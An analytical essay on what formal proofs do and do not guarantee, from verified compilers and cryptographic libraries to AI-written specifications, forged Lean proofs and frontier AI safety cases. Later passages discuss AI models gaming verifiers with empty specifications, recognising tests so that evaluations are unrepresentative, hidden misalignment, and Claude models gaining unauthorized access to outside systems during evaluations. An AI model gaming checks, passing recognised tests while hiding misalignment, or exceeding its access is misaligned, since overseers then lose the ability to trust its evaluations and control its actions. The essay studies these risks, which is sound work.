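In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues used a tool called Csmith to generate random programs and look for compilers that translated them wrongly. They reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. They also tested CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its stages preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found errors in CompCert's unproved front end, and one caused by a specification that left out a size limit in a processor instruction. After about six years of processor time, it had found no errors in the proved optimization stages, although it found errors in the optimization stages of every other compiler tested.

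In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified systems that coordinate several computers over a network. They found 16 bugs, of which 11 were in the code connecting the verified part to the operating system and the network, 3 were in specifications and 2 were in verification tools. They found none in the proved protocols. Fetzer was right that a proof doesn't cover the whole machine, but the CompCert result is hard to reconcile with the idea that proof makes no practical difference.

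### A hundred million attacks on a compression program

A team of ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved it correct in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. One main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. This theorem would also hold for a program that never compressed anything, but lean-zip comes with further proofs about the compression format.

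kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on it by an agent based on Claude. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the agent wouldn't give up on learning that the code was verified. The agent then used *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to make it fail. In about 19 hours and 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory faults in the proved code.

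It did find two bugs elsewhere. One was a memory overflow in the Lean runtime, which affected every version of Lean released up to then. When a program requested an enormous amount of memory, the runtime's arithmetic wrapped around and it reserved only a few bytes. The other was in lean-zip's code for reading archive files, about which the agents had proved nothing. This code did not check the data size stated in a file, so a small file with an enormous stated size could make it run out of memory and crash.

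The experiment is weaker evidence about lean-zip's theorems than a reader might infer from the number of runs. Lean's design prevents most memory faults, even if nobody has proved that a program decompresses correctly. The tools mainly checked for crashes and memory faults, so they could have missed a decompressor that returned the wrong data without crashing. A better test of the theorems would compare lean-zip's output with that of an established program on the same files.

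### Thirteen vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries

Developers have used formal verification more in cryptography than almost anywhere else, because a small error there can expose everybody's messages. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in two libraries by the company Cryspen (called CE Labs in the paper). Nine were in unverified code. One of these made messages fail to decrypt in the messaging app Signal, and another could make a counter wrap around and reuse a number that must never repeat.

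The other four were in specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), from Kobeissi's firm, describes three of them, all in ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key. One involves a formula for restoring a number $y$ that the method has compressed to $d$ bits:

$$\text{Decompress}_d(y) = \left\lfloor \frac{3329\,y + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor$$

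One specification had 1,664, apparently copied from the formula for compression, in place of $2^{d-1}$. With $d = 1$, this error turns 0 into 832 instead of leaving it as 0. Another specification left out a conversion step and so added numbers in two incompatible formats. The third error was a false lemma stating that numbers between 0 and 4,095 always fit into a single bit.

In both cases where the specification was wrong, the code was right. Correct code can't be proved to match a wrong definition, so an attempt to finish the proofs would have failed and exposed the mistake. This contradicts Symbolic Software's statement that even finished proofs would only have shown that the code matched the wrong definition. The errors survived because the build system accepted the relevant proofs without checking them, although the project's documentation listed them as complete.

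Symbolic Software (2026) reported the fourth error a week later, in ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. The developers had described certain processor instructions in axioms, which a proof assumes to be true, and one was false. A false axiom is more serious than an unchecked lemma, because a proof that uses it can pass every check and still have a false conclusion.

On February 12, 2026, Cryspen's chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, answered the earlier criticism in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He accepted responsibility for one of the bugs in unverified code, said that Cryspen documents what it has and hasn't proved, and wrote that nobody had so far found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software published its first three findings about specifications and proofs in response, so Bhargavan's post does not address them. Bhargavan also wrote that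 every change to the code has to pass verification again, but Symbolic Software found no automated process that ever turned on the checks for the slowest proofs.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Symbolic Software sells audits and later released a competitor to one of the libraries. But readers can check the individual errors themselves by putting 0 into the formula. Cryspen has fixed several of the bugs in running code, and a copy of its security advisory, GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26*, credits Kobeissi as the first to report two of them.

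Bhargavan's longer record with an older library, HACL\*, is more favorable to verification. Its developers generated 135,000 lines of code from verified sources, and Firefox and Linux use some of it. They found errors in their specifications twice in nine years. Users more commonly found bugs in about 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code, little more than 1% of the total.

### When AI writes the specification

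People wrote the specifications in Cryspen's libraries. AI models can now write specifications too, and developers often judge these specifications by whether a verifier accepts them. This is a poor test because a verifier will accept a specification that requires nothing.

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that swaps uppercase and lowercase letters. A model wrote a specification requiring each lowercase letter to become *some* uppercase letter, and the verifier accepted it, although a program that turned every lowercase letter into Q would also have passed.

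The researchers scored 14,934 specifications of Java programs that a verifier had accepted. Most came from six language models, and about 750 came from older tools that don't use AI. For each program, the researchers took five inputs with known correct outputs, then altered the outputs to make wrong ones. A *postcondition* is the part of a specification that describes the output. It met their threshold for correctness if it accepted at least three quarters of the right outputs, and their threshold for completeness if it rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones.

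| Result | Share of accepted specifications |
|---|---|
| Correct enough | 65.2% |
| Complete enough | 40.1% |
| Both | 35.6% |
| No postcondition, or the tool had altered the program | 25.7% |

The last group scored zero automatically. A specification with no postcondition does not constrain the output, and one that comes with an altered program may be true only of the altered version.

Specifications can also be empty because of their *precondition*, which states the inputs a program should handle. Houdini, one of the older tools, had the highest acceptance rate, but in 90.7% of its accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition ruled out every valid input. For example, it is easy to prove that a routine sorts every list that is both empty and not empty, because no such list exists.

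Some of the six models were old, and the scores matched human experts' judgment in only 67 of 100 cases, so the percentages are rough. Newer coding agents still had the same problem. Without access to the scores, OpenAI's Codex wrote specifications that were correct, complete enough and accepted by the verifier for 60% of the tasks on one benchmark and 25% on another. When it could see its scores on separate tests, these rates rose to 75% and 41%. Anthropic's Claude Code also improved, but the verifier accepted fewer of its specifications because more informative specifications are harder to prove.

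Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) report a larger gap in *Verified but Vacuous*. They reproduced an existing method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On a standard set of coding problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no postcondition at all. Only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately stated specification, though Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge that a postcondition can be meaningful without such a reference. The method did not call for postconditions, so the fault lies in calling the results verified without saying what the verifier had checked.

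They also built a system that requires every postcondition to refer to a stated specification. Of its fully verified programs, 11.5% failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. The obvious explanation is that the specification doesn't capture the task, although faulty translation from Dafny or a faulty test could also cause a failure.

### Specifications that copy the bug

A verifier is most useful when a program is wrong. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 903 faulty C programs, each with a description of what the program should do, and asked for specifications without mentioning the faults. Only about a quarter of the programs got a specification that was faithful to the description and made verification fail, as it should. Most of the others failed verification for another reason,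 such as an incorrect specification.

Some faulty programs passed, usually because the model had copied the program's error into the specification, and otherwise because the specification was too weak to detect it. Wang and colleagues also tested 500 correct programs in the same way, so we can work out how much a pass should change our minds. The last column assumes that the program was equally likely to be correct or faulty beforehand:

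| Model | Correct programs that passed | Faulty programs that passed | Probability that a program is correct after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 61% |

A pass with GPT-5.5's specification is decent evidence, but a pass with GPT-5.4-mini's is almost no evidence. The models ran with reasoning turned off, so these results probably understate their abilities.

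One of the correct programs counts the cells in a diamond-shaped pattern with the formula $2n(n-1)+1$. When GPT-5.5 had only the program, it put the same formula in the specification, and the verifier accepted it immediately. When it also had the description, which builds the pattern one layer at a time, it based its definition on the description, and the verifier could not prove that the formula matched it. The specification that failed was still the better one, because the one that passed would have been just as easy to prove if the formula had been wrong.

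Mathematicians have the same problem with theorems. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026, and that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. Stating a very complicated theorem can take thousands of lines of definitions. Xena points out that a successful proof is some evidence that these definitions are right, because many mistakes would make the statement false and so impossible to prove. But a mistake can also make the theorem easier to prove, and a successful proof does not help rule out mistakes of that kind.

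Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) complain in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system can change the meaning of an argument when translating it into Lean. If that happens, passing Lean's check doesn't show that the original argument was right. This matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the written proof, but less for software, where any valid proof will do as long as the specification describes what people want the software to do.

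### Forged proofs

Proof checkers can have errors too. According to Computer Things, people worry about this even though it is much rarer than the other ways verified code goes wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar used AI to produce an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. It exploited a flaw in Lean's *kernel*, the small program that checks every proof. Ordinary proofs would not have triggered the flaw, but someone could have used it to forge a proof of anything. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report and released patched versions within days.

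The forged proof also fooled an independent checker, which had an unrelated flaw that its developer had only just fixed. A forger can search for a proof that exploits a flaw in each checker, so their errors can't be treated as independent. If they were independent, and each checker wrongly accepted one bad proof in a thousand, both would accept only one in a million. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) even doubted that independent checkers had ever caught an error that got past a kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system from OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker caught all of them. A second checker therefore seems worth having, although it gives much less protection against a determined forger than the one-in-a-million figure implies.

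Lean's developers have since applied formal verification to the checker itself. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under human supervision. The official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that standard set theory is consistent. A bug in the compiler or runtime could still make the new kernel go wrong, so the developers produced a version in another programming language, which depends on a different compiler.

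Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as checked. The flaw was in the runtime's code for handling text, not in Lean's kernel. Repairs can shrink the trusted base that proof checking relies on or duplicate part of it, but some trusted base always remains.

### From programs to agents

In all these cases, proof removed the errors it covered. The remaining errors were mostly in specifications, in the code between proved and unproved parts, and in the trusted base, with a few in proofs that nobody had run. A count such as nine out of thirteen doesn't measure how error-prone each part is, because reviewers choose where to look and some libraries have far more unverified code than others.

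A Bayesian agent has counterparts to most of these parts:

| Verified program | Bayesian agent |
|---|---|
| Specification | Objective, or definition of harm |
| Assumptions about inputs | Hypothesis class, assumed to contain the truth |
| Connecting code | Sensors and records |
| Trusted base | Whatever calculates the posterior, such as a neural network |
| No close counterpart | Prior |

Comparing an agent's prior to a program's assumption is unfair to the agent, because a prior is a degree of belief that enough inspections can correct. A binary search that assumes its list is sorted will keep giving wrong answers if the list is unsorted. A bad prior behaves like that false assumption only when it assigns zero probability to the truth.

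In most other respects, the agent is worse off. When Cryspen's specification turned 0 into 832, no user was harmed, because programmers had written the code separately and got it right. Verification compares two descriptions of what a program should do, and a mistake in one tends to show up as a mismatch. A Bayesian agent has only one description of what it should do, its objective, and acts on it directly. The robot that counted a collapse as −1 had no second description to check this against, so the error directly affected its behavior. Verification also loses this protection when an AI model copies a program's bug into the specification, because the two descriptions are no longer independent.

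Cryspen's engineers could also look up the correct formula in a published standard, but no such standard exists for harm. Software has the same difficulty whenever a specification has to capture what people want. Computer Things describes several verified programs for *left-padding*, or adding characters to the start of a text until it reaches a given width. The proofs show that the result has the right length by the computer's count. But people want text that looks aligned on a screen, and some writing systems combine several characters into one visible symbol. A complete definition of harm is a lot to expect if nobody has managed to completely specify "looks aligned".

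The trusted base would also be much larger for an agent. Lean's kernel is small enough for specialists to rewrite and prove consistent, and they could repair it in an hour because they could see which check was missing. A neural network that approximates a posterior has billions of weights, and nobody can identify which one makes it overlook a hazard.

The biggest difference is that ordinary programs don't search for gaps in their specifications. No human programmer who wanted a sorting routine would write one that returns nothing, so a weak specification often does no damage. But if developers rewarded an AI system for every routine that passed the verifier, the empty routine would be the easiest way to earn the reward. Kumar's forgery shows that AI can already help people find a gap in a proof checker that experts had missed. An agent that picks the highest-scoring action searches its own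 objective in this way every time it acts. Gaps that stayed harmless for years in verified software could therefore cause trouble much sooner in a capable agent.

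## How much evidence the premises need

A proof limits the risk only when its premises hold, so the total risk also depends on the chance that one of them is false:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm}\mid\text{hold})\,P(\text{hold}) + P(\text{harm}\mid\text{fail})\,P(\text{fail}) \;\le\; P(\text{harm}\mid\text{hold}) + P(\text{fail})$$

Suppose a proof caps the risk of a disaster at one in a million if its premises hold, and we are 99% sure they do. The bound on the overall risk is then about 1%, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the premises are false. Improving the proof's cap to one in a billion would lower the overall bound only from 1.0001% to 1.0000001%, while halving the doubt about the premises would lower it to about 0.5%.

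Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied this reasoning to scientific estimates of catastrophes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports one such estimate, in which a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below $10^{-40}$. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the physics is far larger, so the total risk depends almost entirely on that chance and on how dangerous the collider would be if the physicist were wrong.

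The 1% bound is pessimistic because a false premise does not always cause harm. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report estimates the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate. Engineers can therefore also reduce risk by making a system less dangerous when a premise is false. If a backup prevented nine in ten of the accidents that false premises would cause, the 1% bound would fall to about 0.1%.

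### Adding up the doubts

A safety guarantee for a Bayesian agent needs at least five premises: that the hypothesis class contains a good enough theory, that the prior gives this theory enough weight, that the objective captures what people care about, that the computer approximates the posterior well, and that the software and hardware carry out the design. If each premise is 95% likely to be true and they are independent, the chance that at least one is false is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. Without independence, that chance could be anywhere from 5% to 25%. To keep it to at most 1% without assuming independence, we would need 99.8% confidence in each premise.

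Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, did a similar calculation for part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This part claims that within seven days, the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline. They assigned illustrative confidence levels of 60%, 90% and 80% to the three main supporting claims, and allowed for some further doubt about the steps between them. Overall confidence was 20% if the doubts were independent, and zero under a more cautious method that adds up the doubts. Reaching 95% overall would take about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components, which Barrett and colleagues expect to be very hard for claims about the future.

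Such probabilities may be guesses, but rough figures are enough to show whether the proof or the premises contribute more to the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested figures, since doing nothing is also a choice. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgment to remain part of any case for a system's dependability. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. A machine-checked proof is surely more reliable than that, but its premises about the world may not be.

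A second argument for the same conclusion can help, but as with Lean's proof checkers, the two may not fail independently. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and half of that doubt comes from an assumption they share, the chance that both are flawed is about 0.5%, rather than the 0.01% that independence would give. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes this problem in software. When separate teams write versions of the same program, the versions fail together more often than independence predicts, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. Two guardrails trained on the same text would probably miss some of the same cases too.

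### Evidence for each premise

| Premise | Evidence for it | What this evidence can't establish | How failure would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis class is adequate | Posterior predictive checks | That it covers hazards missing from the data | Observations that every hypothesis considered improbable, or an accident nobody had modeled |
| The prior gives the truth enough weight | Prior sensitivity analysis; records of past hazards | That any of the priors tried is right | Decisions that change with the prior, or a belief the agent never tests |
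| The objective is right | Comparison with cases people have judged | That it is right in cases nobody has judged | High scores for results people dislike |
| The computer approximates the posterior | Exact answers on small problems; consistency checks | Accuracy where nobody can calculate the exact answer | Estimates that change with the wording or with more computing power |
| The system carries out the design | Verified code, audits, deliberately induced faults | That unproved code, settings and hardware are correct | Crashes, contradictory logs or unexpected connections |

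In a *posterior predictive check*, statisticians simulate data from the fitted model and compare them with the real data. The robot that surveyed bridges and weather became nearly certain of a theory that put weak bridges at 0.5%. This theory predicts about 5 weak bridges in 1,000, give or take 2, but the robot has seen about 50. Bayes' rule still favored the theory because the rule only compared it with a rival that fit even worse. The check would expose the problem by comparing the theory's predictions with the data.

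The check's result depends on which quantities people think to count. For the coin that always alternates, the model correctly predicts about 500 heads in 1,000 flips. It also predicts that the coin will switch between heads and tails about 500 times, but the real number is 999. Someone who counts only the heads will miss this error.

A *prior sensitivity analysis* repeats the calculation with different priors to see whether the decision changes. Suppose a confident agent starts with an estimate that 0.1% of bridges are weak, and holds it as firmly as if it had inspected 1,000 bridges. An open-minded agent starts at 5%, with the weight of only 20 inspections. After 100 real inspections that find 5 weak bridges, their estimates are 0.5% and 5%, and only the confident agent would cross a bridge that passed the sensor's test. After 1,000 inspections that find 50, the estimates are 2.6% and 5%,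 and both agents would take the detour. Engineers can use the analysis to estimate how much data they need before the choice of prior stops affecting the decision.

Sometimes no amount of data is enough. The robot that feared permanent punishment for leaving its habit would leave if it put the chance of punishment below 60%, but following the habit never changes that probability. A sensitivity analysis would show that the decision depends entirely on the prior, but not whether the fear is justified. The analysis could also be falsely reassuring if every prior it compared assigned zero probability to the same real danger.

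Engineers can test an objective by describing situations, asking people which actions are acceptable, and comparing the answers with the objective. A single question could reveal the flaw in the objective that counted a collapse as −1, because a robot with that objective would cross a bridge with a 34% chance of being weak, and few people would. If the objective matches people's judgments in all of 300 randomly chosen cases, engineers can be 95% confident that it disagrees with them in fewer than 1 in 100 cases of the same kind.

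An agent picks the actions with the highest scores, so a test that has people judge high-scoring actions is better than one that uses random actions. A search program could find these high-scoring actions. Even this test could miss actions that only a more capable agent would find, and people may misjudge plans whose consequences they don't understand.

An approximate posterior has the same problem when an agent searches over actions. Suppose a network badly underestimates the harm from one action in 10,000. A test of 1,000 random actions has a 90% chance of missing every such action, but an agent that searches through 100,000 actions will find about ten of them.

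As for implementation, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes in its 2026 risk report on the model Mythos Preview. It did not think these errors posed significant safety risks for that model, but wrote that the same standard of rigor would not be enough for more capable models.

Runtime monitors can check some premises while the system is in use, but a monitor that flags only surprises will miss a wrong objective, because an agent can perfectly predict a collapse that its objective doesn't penalize. Barrett and colleagues also point out that developers rely on monitoring because they can't foresee every new kind of attack, but for the same reason can't be sure that a monitor would detect one. They suggest more emphasis on resilience, which means limiting the damage when something unforeseen happens.

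### How many trials it takes

If a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial, the chance that $n$ independent trials produce no failure is $(1-p)^n$. For $p$ = 1/10,000, this drops to 5% after

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0001)} \approx 29{,}956$$

trials. So about 30,000 trials without a failure give 95% confidence that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000. To show that failures are rarer than one in a million, testers need about three million failure-free trials.

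In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli used the same probability model to argue that testing can't establish the reliability that aircraft need. In their example, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

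Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. If someone with no prior opinion watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, they should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000. To conclude from the same test that the program will probably last a million hours, they would essentially have to have believed it before the test. Testing can therefore support a modest claim, but an extreme one also needs a strong prior, which itself needs evidence.

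Prior confidence in a system can come from the record of the method that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini apply Laplace's rule of succession to this record. If we knew nothing about a method beforehand and it has succeeded in all ten previous uses, the rule gives it a 92% chance of succeeding next time. This figure is probably too high for AI, because each new model differs from the last and developers may not know whether the earlier ones were really successes.

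### When trials are not representative

These calculations assume that the trials are *representative*, meaning that testers draw them from the same mix of situations as real use. Suppose the robot crosses 30,000 bridges safely in dry weather, but 10% of its crossings in real use are in rain. The trials don't rule out that the robot would fail on every wet crossing, which would make its overall failure rate about 10%. An AI system's environment can change in many ways after release, for example when users give it new tools or when other AI systems learn to exploit it.

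A system that recognizes tests also makes the trials unrepresentative. If it recognizes 99% of them and behaves well whenever it does, only about 300 of the 30,000 trials show how it behaves when it thinks its actions are real. If all 300 go well, testers can conclude only that failures in such situations are rarer than about 1 in 100. In practice, they would not know which trials the system had recognized, or how many. If it recognizes every test, running more tests of the same kind will not help.

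### Two safety standards for cars

The car industry divides this work between two standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, and assumes that the intended function is safe. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that remain when nothing has broken. In one of its examples, an automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway. In another, an incomplete specification of following distance makes a car drive too close to the one in front.

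In the bridge example, the first standard would apply to a faulty chip that corrupts the robot's posterior, and the second to a sensor that passes 90% of weak bridges or a penalty of −1 for a collapse. A coherence proof helps mainly with the first kind of problem, because it shows that the robot's reasoning follows the design.

ISO asks developers to look for *triggering conditions*, such as the confusing road sign, and to evaluate known scenarios and the remaining risk from unknown ones. They must also keep watching for problems after the cars are on the road. Their evidence can include an endurance run without hazardous behavior, but they again have to decide how many hours would be enough. ISO notes that these hazards are particularly relevant to machine learning, so its standard is a reasonable model for AI developers.

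### Assurance cases for frontier AI

An *assurance case*, or safety case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UK nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which put the risk that the company's deployed models would sabotage important work at very low but not fully negligible. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* calls the report the first thing like a safety case from a model developer. The outside reviewer, METR, which evaluates AI models, asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions METR expected its assessment to depend on (METR, 2025). This is a sensible way to check premises, although METR could not publish the answers.

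Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, makes three main claims about what to expect from experience with earlier models, what Anthropic found when it tested the model's behavior, and whether the model could have undermined those tests. The last claim is about whether the tests were representative. METR (2026) agreed with the overall conclusion but found several subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR was also more confident partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without major incidents, which is evidence that nobody can have before a release.

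Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what the developers intended. One is that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to cause problems, an examination of the training it actually used, and tests of the models. Based on any one of these alone, it rates such unnoticed misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

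Combining them into "very unlikely" is reasonable if they are sufficiently independent and the tests work. With invented numbers, suppose the other evidence leaves a 10% chance of hidden misalignment, a misaligned model passes the tests 20% of the time, and a good model always passes. A pass then lowers the chance to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 2.2\%$$

If a misaligned model can always recognize the tests and pass them, the chance stays at 10%. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that models may recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

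Another claim is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. This is the counterpart of assuming that the truth is in the hypothesis class. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* rewrites the argument as a sum of three risks, each the product of three probabilities, and finds that the report doesn't rate one of the probabilities. A cautious reader would have to set that probability to 1. Ratings in words also make the total hard to check. If "unlikely" means 10% to one reader and 1% to another, two such factors multiply to 1% for the first and 0.01% for the second.

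The outside reviewers had different amounts of access to Anthropic's evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the report itself for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, so they could judge whether the report's conclusions followed but could not inspect the underlying data. METR's reviewers saw extensive private data for the section on AI that automates AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agree that the catastrophic risk was low, but consider it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

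In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object more broadly that AI safety cases tend to rest on developers having found no problems when they were ready to deploy the system. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and that testing is only one part of the case. Anthropic's August report partly meets this objection by using the training process as evidence. But engineers understand how a design decision affects an engine far better than anyone understands how a training decision affects a model's aims.

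Premises about the tests can also be false. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which it believed Claude could have been online. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them.

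Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Even if those four were typical, finding all of them gives 95% confidence only that the search catches more than about 47% of such incidents.
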